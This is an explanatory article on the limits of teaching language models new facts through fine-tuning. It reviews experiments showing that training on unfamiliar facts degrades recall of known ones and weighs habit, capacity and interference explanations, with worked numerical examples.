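# Limits of teaching language models new factual knowledge through fine-tuning

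## What does it mean to teach a language model a fact?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model. A developer trains the model on a comparatively small set of new examples until its output resembles them. This is a good way to fix a tone or a format. Many developers also hope to teach the model facts this way, such as the contents of a company's manuals or the events of the past year, but fine-tuning has been much less successful at this. In a small fine-tune, the model learns new facts slowly, and the training can damage what it knew before. Training on far more text, in more varied wording, works considerably better. This also matters for safety, because anyone can fine-tune a model whose files are public, including to teach it information that its developer deliberately left out.

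### Weights, tokens and loss

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are mostly common words and fragments of rarer ones. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are usually billions of numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. A model can state someone's birthplace if its weights make the right town probable after the right words, even though they contain no table of people and towns.

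A language model whose training text never mentioned Odile Marrack, an invented person, might assign the token "Tromsø" a probability of 0.001 after the words "The birthplace of Odile Marrack is". To teach the model that she was born in Tromsø, training computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that comes next in the training text. Here the loss is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. An algorithm then calculates how each weight contributed to the loss and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If many such steps raise the probability to 0.5, the loss on that token falls to 0.69, and the model names Tromsø about half the time when it completes that sentence. Putting a fact into the weights consists only of this process, so it matters a great deal which tokens the loss counts and how often they appear.

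### Four routes for one birthplace

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model trains on web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, and every token contributes to the loss. Marrack's birthplace might occur once in a gallery's biography of her, where "Tromsø" is one prediction target among hundreds. Repetition makes up for this weak signal, at least for famous people, whose birthplaces appear in many documents and wordings. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, attributes most of a model's knowledge to this stage.

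Continued pretraining resumes the same training on a finished model with new documents, usually from one field. The gallery could feed the model its whole archive as plain text, and the loss would again count every token. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, a comparison of ways to add knowledge to a model, explain that developers normally take much smaller training steps at this stage, because large ones would overwrite what the model had learned. If the archive is small, the developer can have another model restate it in many ways and train on the restatements, a method called synthetic continued pretraining.

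Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs instead of documents: an input, "What is Odile Marrack's birthplace?", and the output that the model should give, "Tromsø". The model still predicts one token after another, but the loss usually counts only the output. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) puts the options into one formula, with a weight λp for the tokens of the prompt and λr for those of the response:

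loss = −(λp × total log-probability of the prompt tokens + λr × total log-probability of the response tokens) ÷ number of tokens with a non-zero weight

Conventional SFT sets λp to 0 and λr to 1. Setting both to 1 gives the next-token loss used in pretraining. The usual argument for ignoring the prompt is that users will write the questions, so the model doesn't need to learn to produce them. The drawback is that, for a fact like Marrack's birthplace, the example trains the model on little more than the word "Tromsø".

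The same paper argues that the convention may make a model perform poorly on unfamiliar prompts and overfit to common patterns of response. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that when the training answers are short, giving the prompt a small weight, between 0.01 and 0.5, improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. These findings are about following instructions, and it would be a stretch to apply them to learning facts.

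Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so it involves no loss. In the version Ovadia and colleagues describe, a separate embedding model turns each document in a collection into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The system converts each question in the same way, finds the few documents whose lists match best, and puts their text in front of the question. Marrack's biography is then part of the input, and the model only has to find the town in it. If the search misses the biography, the model has to rely on its weights, and earlier successful searches have added nothing about Marrack to them.

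### Testing what the weights hold

A test of a model's knowledge must therefore specify what the model is given. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the term "closed-book question answering" for tests that give the model only the question, so that a right answer must come from the weights. In an open-book test, the input also contains a text with the answer. A retrieval system provides this kind of input whenever its search finds such a text.

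Ovadia and colleagues say that a model knows a fact if it answers questions about the fact accurately and consistently, and can tell true statements about it from false ones. In practice they use a cruder measure, the share of multiple-choice questions that the model gets right. They credit a model with some knowledge of a subject if that share is higher than random guessing would produce, which is 25% with four options. This is a weak test, and they concede that a model with good reasoning can pass it by educated guesswork, so a single correct answer about Marrack would prove very little.

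### How much text each stage uses

The four routes differ greatly in scale. The largest are developers' own training runs, such as those documented in *K2-Horizon*, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes two large Chinese models, and in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The smallest are run by ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for users of its service, sets a minimum of ten examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50. Academic experiments fall in between. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of how to change a model's beliefs after the fact, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a small pool of documents and then on 200,000 instruction examples.

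| Training run | Stage | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, larger model | Pretraining | 33 trillion |
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | Pretraining | 15.1 trillion |
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | Mid-training | 1.9 trillion |
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | SFT | 330 billion |
| Ettinger and colleagues | Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion |
| Ettinger and colleagues | Mid-training | 100 billion |
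| *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* | Further training on documents | 27 million |
| *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* | SFT, 200,000 examples | about 250 million |
| OpenAI, 100 examples | SFT | about 125,000 |

The last figure is an estimate that assumes each example runs to 1,250 tokens, the average in the row above it, which is more than a question about a birthplace would need. Even so, pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model used about 120 million times as much text. Pretraining also takes longer. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base training of their larger model, using up to 1,024 processors, whereas OpenAI tells customers to expect a fine-tuning job to take minutes or hours.

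Token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable, because each developer may split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text by its own method, and more than 15 trillion by any of the other methods its developers tried. This difference of about a fifth hardly matters when the factor being considered is 120 million.

The training stages in the table overlap in size. Mid-training is a developer's own continuation of pretraining on more select text, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading coding models are now mid-trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Yet K2-Horizon's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage is larger than all of Olmo 3's mid-training. The stages also share methods. The training run in *Closing the Loop* (2026) used about 100 billion tokens of mid-training text in the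 form of instructions and responses, and counted the loss only on the responses. The term "supervised fine-tuning" therefore describes the format of the training data, not the amount. People who say that fine-tuning cannot teach facts nearly always mean fine-tuning at the bottom of the table.

### Knowledge, skill and disposition

Fine-tuning can improve a model without teaching it anything about the world. It helps to distinguish a model's knowledge (that Marrack was born in Tromsø) from its skills (finding the birthplace in a long biography) and its tendencies (whether it names a town even when it hasn't learned the answer).

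The K2-Horizon results show that a model can give far fewer false answers without giving more correct ones, so a fall in errors is not a good reason to infer new knowledge. After mid-training, the developers put their largest model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favors the attempts that succeed, and then through the SFT stage. Its success rate on a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal rose from 37.8% to 70.2%, while its accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of factual recall, went from 23.5% to 23.0%. But among the questions it did not get right, the share on which it declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer rose from 15.1% to 74.7%. False answers therefore fell from roughly 65 per hundred questions to roughly 20. The flat accuracy does not prove that SFT at this scale cannot add facts, because the developers were mostly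 teaching the model to carry out tasks.

A model can evidently also learn to read while retaining little factual knowledge. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymized text so that they would learn language but few facts. One with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.9% on a closed-book test, compared with 34.7% for its ordinary counterpart. These models are meant to answer from a passage in the input, and at that task their confidence matched their accuracy better than the ordinary models' did.

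### Acquiring a fact and bringing one out

Fine-tuning can also improve factual accuracy without teaching the model new facts. Suppose an obscure painter's birthplace appeared a few times in the pretraining text, but the model gets it wrong when asked. A developer then fine-tunes the model on a thousand questions about other people's birthplaces, and it now answers correctly about the painter. The training brought out a fact that the weights already held. Ovadia and colleagues observe that much of what is called adding knowledge is a refresher of this kind, since pretraining text covers even niche subjects.

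Zhou and colleagues proposed a strong form of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in 2023. According to the hypothesis, models learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches them which style and format to use. Their evidence was that training a pretrained model on 1,000 examples could make it follow instructions well. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which should not happen if the model had already learned everything it needed in pretraining.

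Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the dispute measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task, when the program may use the model's weights. If the weights already contain most of what the task requires, the program can be short. They tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, and found that a program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, was enough for strong performance on some of these. With a model that had only been pretrained, the best scores could require megabytes or gigabytes. Later training cut that by several orders of magnitude. Both camps were therefore partly right, because the ability is there after pretraining but can take a long program to reach.

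None of this helps with Odile Marrack, because the weights contain nothing about her. The program must itself contain her birthplace, which takes only about 20 bits if there are a million possible towns. It is harder to get training to store those bits so that the model can use them to answer a differently worded question. Researchers who want to study acquisition alone must therefore make sure the model did not already know the facts. Some invent people, and Ovadia and colleagues wrote 910 questions about events later than their models' training text. Others first sort facts into Known and Unknown by asking the model about each one repeatedly.

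### Open weights and derivatives

OpenAI's customers fine-tune models on OpenAI's machines and under its rules, though the company is winding down the service and has closed it to new users. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon, publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and retrain them. Some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, also publish the training data and intermediate versions. A derivative is a model that someone makes by fine-tuning, merging or otherwise modifying a released one. The original developer has no technical means of recalling the weights or approving what others train into them.

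### The advice of 2023

Well before most of the experiments, developers had a rule of thumb against using fine-tuning to teach models knowledge. OpenAI gave this advice in *Question answering using embeddings-based search* (2022), a tutorial it has since revised and then archived, calling fine-tuning "less reliable for factual recall" and better suited to specialized tasks or styles. Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted the advice on April 15 from Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Sanders grants that fine-tuning can seem the natural choice because models got all their other knowledge from training.

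The tutorial argues by analogy. Weights are like long-term memory, and fine-tuning is like studying for an exam a week away, when the model may forget details or misremember them. Text in the input is like notes open during the exam. The one drawback the tutorial mentions is that a model can only take in so much text at once. It gives the limit for OpenAI's models of the time as 128,000 tokens, or about 384 pages. The DeepSeek-V4 models accept a million tokens, so this drawback has shrunk. The rest of the advice is a claim about how reliably training stores facts, but the tutorial gives no figures for how often a fine-tuned model forgets or misremembers them.

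## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it does not know?

Most later work on this question builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Several researchers had conjectured that training a model to state facts it has never learned also trains it to make facts up. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues checked whether the model already knew the fact in each training example. They could then vary the proportion of new facts and keep everything else the same.

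Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google language model. They started from the base version, which has only been pretrained. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into short questions with short answers. They chose 12 relations at random, including birthplace, spouse, record label and capital city. They also made sure that no person, place or thing appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining, not from its fine-tuning examples.

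Gekhman and colleagues used only real facts. They had considered invented ones, but most new facts a model is given concern people and places already in its training data, so an invented person like Odile Marrack is a special case. A false fact about a real person may contradict something the model has already learned, and the experiment would then measure how the model revises an old fact.

### Sorting the questions

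A base model has had no training in answering questions, so each prompt began with four solved questions of the same kind. The model answered every question under ten such prompts, each with different examples. For each prompt, it gave one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. This produced 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. Gekhman and colleagues then sorted the questions into four categories.

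| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct |

One of the questions was "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The answer is Punta Gorda, in Belize. The model's greedy answer was Punta Gorda under some prompts and Belmopan, the capital of Belize, under others, so the question was MaybeKnown. If all ten greedy answers had been Punta Gorda, it would have been HighlyKnown. If Punta Gorda had appeared only among the sampled answers, it would have been WeaklyKnown, and if Punta Gorda had never appeared, it would have been Unknown. About a third of the 81,700 training questions were Unknown.

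The Unknown label means that the model never produced the answer, but its weights may still contain some trace of it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from three other models and trained a classifier to judge from the models' internal activity whether an answer was right. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that leading models could complete 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts when given the text that originally preceded them. Without step-by-step reasoning, the same models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when asked about them in other ways.

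A set of Unknown questions may therefore contain some facts that are in the weights but hard to recall and others that are absent. A model probably learns the two kinds at different speeds. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on the identifiers of medical terms. Term-identifier pairs with more latent knowledge had an early learning rate of 21.1% per epoch (one pass through the training set), against 9.7% for pairs with less. In the PaLM experiment, the Unknown label was reliable in practice, since no fine-tuned version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

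### Early stopping and fifty epochs

Every training set had 6,142 questions. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown questions from 0% to 100%. They drew these questions from all 12 relations so that the mix of subjects stayed the same. They trained for 50 epochs and measured accuracy on a separate set of development questions after each epoch. Early stopping means keeping the version of the model that does best on the development questions, which here came after 5 to 10 epochs.

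The model took much longer to fit the Unknown examples than the Known ones, where fitting an example means giving the trained answer to the training question. When half the training examples were Known and half Unknown, the model had fitted most of the Known examples by the early-stopping point but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it fitted the rest, its accuracy on the development questions fell. Accuracy on the test questions was also lower when the training set contained more Unknown examples, and longer training usually widened the gap between training sets with more and fewer of them.

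A larger Unknown share also means fewer Known examples, so this comparison alone can't show that the Unknown ones do harm. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the Unknown examples from each mixture and trained on what was left. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the full mixtures did clearly worse than those trained on only the Known examples, and the gap grew with the Unknown share. The models trained on only Known examples got only slightly worse between early stopping and 50 epochs, so most of the harm from long training came from the Unknown examples.

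The model did eventually learn the new facts, but slowly. By the fiftieth epoch it answered every training question correctly, whatever the mixture, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning cannot put facts into a model. This was an easy test of learning, though, since the model only had to repeat the answer to a question it had seen 50 times in the same wording.

### The price of each new fact

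Gekhman and colleagues summed up these results in a linear regression, using the test accuracy after every epoch for all the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of Known fitted) − 8.3 × (share of Unknown fitted)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set, and accuracy is in percent. The R² is 0.86, so the formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy. Suppose half the training examples are Known and half are Unknown. When the model has fitted all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%. Fitting the Unknown examples too lowers this by 8.3 × 0.5 points, to 36.4%, which is slightly below the 36.9% the formula gives for a model that has fitted nothing.

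The actual half-and-half run scored 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula's predictions are more than two points too low at both points in training, but it predicts the 4.2-point fall almost exactly. The regression can't establish a cause by itself, because both shares rise as training goes on, but the filtering experiment does establish one.

As the model fitted Unknown facts, its accuracy also fell on relations that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues had held back seven relations, including who founded a company and who wrote a book. The drop on these was at most 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations in the training data. The corresponding regression has coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model slightly worse at naming a company's founder.

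### Training on one category at a time

A further set of runs used training sets drawn from a single category, again with 6,142 questions each.

| Training questions | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
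| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

In the Unknown-only run, overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, which is lower than the 28.6% the regression would predict. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly under all ten prompts, fell from 95.6% to 55.8% after the model learned some six thousand unrelated facts.

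Training on MaybeKnown facts worked best. Compared with training on HighlyKnown facts, it raised early-stopping accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other questions. None of the test facts were in the training data, so the gain came from bringing out facts already stored in the model. The result also counts against the strongest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the two runs used the same format and differed only in the choice of facts.

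Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown half of a mixed training set with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 epochs, so it no longer declined with longer training. At early stopping, the model answered about 36% of all test questions correctly (58.7% × 61.8%), compared with 43% for the ordinary model, but it gave wrong answers to only about 22%, compared with 57%.

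### What one model and short answers leave open

The experiment used only one model because sorting the questions and training for 50 epochs took so much computation. The training data contained only questions with answers a few words long, whereas a typical instruction dataset has long answers to all kinds of requests. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. This was a little strict, but in a sample of 100 answers marked wrong, 90 were actually wrong.

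The paper's title is about hallucination, but its experiments mostly measure test accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question the model knew before. They argue that accuracy can stand in for this because the model can't answer Unknown test questions in any run, so any difference in accuracy between two runs must come from questions it used to know. The table above supports this. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model has lost the fact or still holds it but no longer produces it, and the paper counts both as hallucination.

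### Results on other models

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the design on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and replicated the basic finding. Accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts dropped by about 15 points, with no such drop when they trained on Known facts alone.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sorted location questions into five levels by how well the model already knew the answers, then trained for one epoch on 1,920 questions from a single level. After training on facts it had never got right, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered 72.1% of the questions it had known best, compared with 89.8% after training on its best-known facts. For the 8-billion version, the figures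 were 83.5% and 93.2%, so being larger did not protect the model. As in the PaLM experiment, facts the model half knew made the best training data overall. At every level, 240 examples were enough, and adding more often made the results worse. With never-known facts, the 8-billion model scored 8.9 points lower after 1,920 examples than after 240.

Training on Known facts also carries some risk. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on only MaybeKnown facts, then categorized all the facts again. For Qwen2-7B, about 21% of the HighlyKnown facts had dropped to a lower category, while 3% of the Unknown ones had risen to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 14% and 8%. Some of this movement is chance, since one wrong answer under greedy decoding removes a fact from HighlyKnown, and categories shift somewhat even when the same model is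 tested twice. But Li and colleagues judged that much of it was due to the training.

### Which questions suffer

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined more closely where the damage occurs. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the facts about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining on reworded biographies. They used half of these 2,000 people as the source of Known facts for fine-tuning and the other half for testing. The Unknown facts came from the remaining 1,000 people, who were not in the pretraining data. They fine-tuned a baseline model on Known facts of all four types. In each of four variants, they replaced all the facts of one type with Unknown ones.

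Most of the accuracy loss was on the type of fact that was Unknown. When the birth years were Unknown, accuracy on the test people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, but accuracy on their death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. Each of the four variants lost more than half its accuracy on the type that was Unknown. Accuracy on real questions from EntityQuestions fell from the baseline's 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. The pattern also appeared when Dang and colleagues trained on real facts. Accuracy fell by 37% relative to the baseline on the affected type, 3% on the other trained types and 7% on a broader test. With invented people, Qwen3-8B lost 81% on the affected type and Qwen2.5-32B lost 74%, both after one epoch.

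How Unknown facts were spread across the training data also mattered. In one series of experiments, Dang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the facts for one type of question with Unknown facts and kept the remaining Known ones. Accuracy fell slowly at first, then steeply once Unknown facts dominated. In a second series, they used the same Unknown facts but removed the Known ones of that type, and accuracy collapsed even when there were few Unknown facts. They conclude that a question type made up entirely of new facts does more harm than a high overall share of new facts. Gekhman and colleagues could hardly have seen this effect because they spread their Unknown questions across all the relations. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own product codes, none of which the model has seen, would be close to the conditions of the second series.

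These results make early stopping look less reliable. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already lost 52% of its accuracy on the affected type after one epoch, before it had fitted most of its Unknown facts (about half after three epochs and over 95% after 20). Part of the disagreement with the PaLM result arises because Dang and colleagues replaced Known examples with Unknown ones, so their variants also missed the benefit of training on Known facts. Even in the PaLM experiment, the Unknown-only model trailed the MaybeKnown-only one by six points at early stopping. But that gap is far too small to explain a loss of half, so early stopping may not be enough.

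New facts inside reasoning tasks had similar effects. One task asked for the tenth anniversary of a person's death, with the steps written out in the training answers. After training on this task with Unknown people, the model's accuracy on it for known people fell from 67.7% to 9.1%, while its accuracy on the other reasoning tasks barely changed. On average, accuracy fell more on plain questions about the same people than on the other reasoning tasks. This result is noisier, because accuracy on questions about fields of study ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% across runs.

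Dang and colleagues found a simple remedy, which is to train on some Known facts last. When Known facts made up the final 20% of a training set that otherwise contained only Unknown facts, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on Known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. The remedy still helped when the Known facts came from other types of question.

### Real instruction data

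Developers quickly applied the finding. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites Gekhman and colleagues for the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Meta generated questions from passages of its pretraining data, sampled the model's answers, and wrote refusals for questions the model consistently got wrong.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the principle on 3,468 ordinary prompts with crowd-written responses. One response may contain a dozen or more claims, so they sorted claims instead of questions. For each factual claim, a helper model wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each one twice. A claim counted as Known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The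 helper model then rewrote each response without the failed claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. Becker and colleagues call this method Recall Rewrite and compared it with UNITcut, an existing method that drops claims to which the base model assigns a low probability.

The fine-tuned models then wrote biographies of 500 people. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

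| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones, mainly because the model refused to write about half of the people. The ordinary model had made things up about most of these people. UNITcut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones, so a model can become more accurate without saying much less. On a second test, which covered about 500 varied subjects, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2%. It also helped Olmo 3 7B, and scores on coding, mathematics and other general tests hardly changed.

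Becker and colleagues also ran a version of the PaLM experiment, changing only the share of Known claims among the factual claims in the responses. Each training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. When all the factual claims were Known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported. The figure fell to 39.5% with half of them Known and 39.1% with none Known. The relation was linear in the PaLM regression, but here nearly all of the drop came with the first half of the Unknown claims. The responses with no Known claims also contained fewer claims, which makes the comparison slightly less exact, and three data points from one model are too few to establish the shape of the relation. If the pattern holds more widely, though, developers will gain little from removing unfamiliar claims from an instruction dataset unless they remove nearly all of them.

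## Why does learning new facts make a model wrong about old ones?

In the PaLM experiment, a model that learned about six thousand unfamiliar facts began to get familiar ones wrong, although the new facts did not contradict the old ones. Researchers have proposed three explanations, which lead to different remedies.

According to the habit explanation, fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in a 2023 lecture. In an account of his argument by The Decoder, a technology news site, a training question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the answer, "Solo", was not in the pretraining data, training on it teaches the model to give answers it doesn't know, even though "Solo" is correct. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the point more generally. The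 person who writes the training answers knows things the model doesn't, so a model that imitates this person must guess the missing information and write as confidently as if it knew.

According to the capacity explanation, a model has a finite number of weights, and once they are nearly full, new facts can only enter by displacing old ones. The interference explanation applies even when the model has spare capacity. If a model represents similar things in similar ways, changing its weights to teach it that an unfamiliar city is in Greece will also alter what it computes for cities it already knows.

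These explanations predict different patterns of damage. If habit is the cause, unfamiliar facts should do about the same harm whatever their topic. A shortage of room should cause widespread damage that grows with the number of new facts. Interference should mainly affect old facts that resemble the new ones.

### City-like names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues set out to separate the three. They began with their repeat of the PaLM experiment, in which they mainly trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Within two epochs, the model had learned the question format and answered 93% of held-out HighlyKnown questions correctly. The drop of about 15 points mentioned earlier came as the model learned the Unknown facts, and it stopped once the model had learned them all. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended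 at about 85% after mixed training and 95–97% after training on Known facts alone.

Accuracy fell more for facts the model knew less securely. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, it dropped from about 64% to 43%. The pattern was reversed for WeaklyKnown questions, where mixed training left accuracy almost unchanged at about 15%, but training on only HighlyKnown facts cut it to 4–5%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that such training reinforces a way of retrieving facts that suits the well-stored ones. Training on familiar facts is therefore riskier for facts a model barely knows than for those it knows well.

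In the main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented places. Every training question asked which country a place was in, and every answer was a real country chosen at random. The names were the only thing that varied, and were either recombined pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Each run used between a thousand and a million places, and the model learned all of them.

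Accuracy on real places the model had known fell by 39 points from its peak with a million city-like names, but never by more than 4 points with random identifiers, however many there were. Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

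| Names of the 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

All four rows had the same number of new facts, the same question and the same possible answers, so a general habit of answering or a shortage of space should have done equal harm in each. But this was a mild test of the capacity explanation. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so even a million places would need only about 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights. Lack of space therefore doesn't explain why the model was wrong about Milan, but the experiment didn't test a model that was nearly full.

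The habit explanation could still hold in a narrower form if the model learned to guess only about things that look like places. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) proposes a similar mechanism. A model trained on little-known facts can learn to rely on the relation, such as "the answer is a country", to make a plausible guess. When someone later asks about a real but obscure place, the guess can override the right answer. Training on random identifiers offers the same incentive to guess, yet it did almost no damage. But a model can tell an identifier from a city, and the habit might spread more to things that more closely resemble the training examples, so the table alone doesn't rule out this narrower explanation.

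Measurements inside the model are stronger evidence against the explanation that it only becomes more willing to guess. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the representations of held-out known places moved during training. In every run, they moved by about 5% while the model learned the question format. With random identifiers they then stopped moving, but with city-like names they kept moving, reaching about 11%. So the training changed how the model represented the known places, which a greater willingness to guess would not require.

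### One update in small numbers

To explain why resemblance should matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual memory as an associative memory, a matrix that pairs subjects with answers. Each subject x has a key k(x), the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each answer y has a vector u(y) of its own. The memory W is a sum over all stored facts:

W = sum of u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ

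Each term is a rank-one matrix, meaning that a single column of numbers and a single row determine all its entries. To answer a question about x, the model gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest:

score of y for x = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

Now the model trains on a new fact. The gradient of the loss with respect to each answer's score is the probability the model gives that answer, minus 1 if the answer is the right one. Each score depends on W through u(y) and k(new), so a training step of size η changes the memory by

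ΔW = η (u(right answer) − ū) k(new)ᵀ

where ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. This is another rank-one matrix. Its effect on a fact that was already stored comes from multiplying it by the old subject's key:

change in the score of y for the old subject = η × [u(y) · (u(right answer) − ū)] × [k(new) · k(old)]

The old subject appears only in the last bracket, which is the overlap between the two keys. If that overlap is zero, a step of any size leaves the old fact unchanged.

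Suppose the only possible answers are Italy, with the vector (1, 0), and Greece, with (0, 1). The memory holds one fact, that Milan is in Italy, and Milan's key is (1, 0). Milan therefore scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. The model next learns that Bergadena, with the key (0.8, 0.6), is in Greece. Because this key overlaps with Milan's by 0.8, Bergadena starts with scores of 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, which give probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. The term u(Greece) − ū is therefore (−0.69, 0.69). With η set to 1, one step raises Bergadena's score for Greece to 0.69 and lowers its score for Italy to 0.11, so the model has learned the new fact. The same step changes Milan's scores by 0.8 times as much, lowering its score for Italy to 0.45 and raising its score for Greece to 0.55.

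If the new place is instead named by an identifier whose key overlaps with Milan's by only 0.1, the same procedure teaches the model that the new place is in Greece and moves Milan's scores by 0.05.

| Scores for Milan | Italy | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| After learning about the identifier | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| After learning about Bergadena | 0.45 | 0.55 |

After one training step on Bergadena, the model places Milan in Greece. Real training steps are far smaller, so a real model makes this kind of mistake only after many steps.

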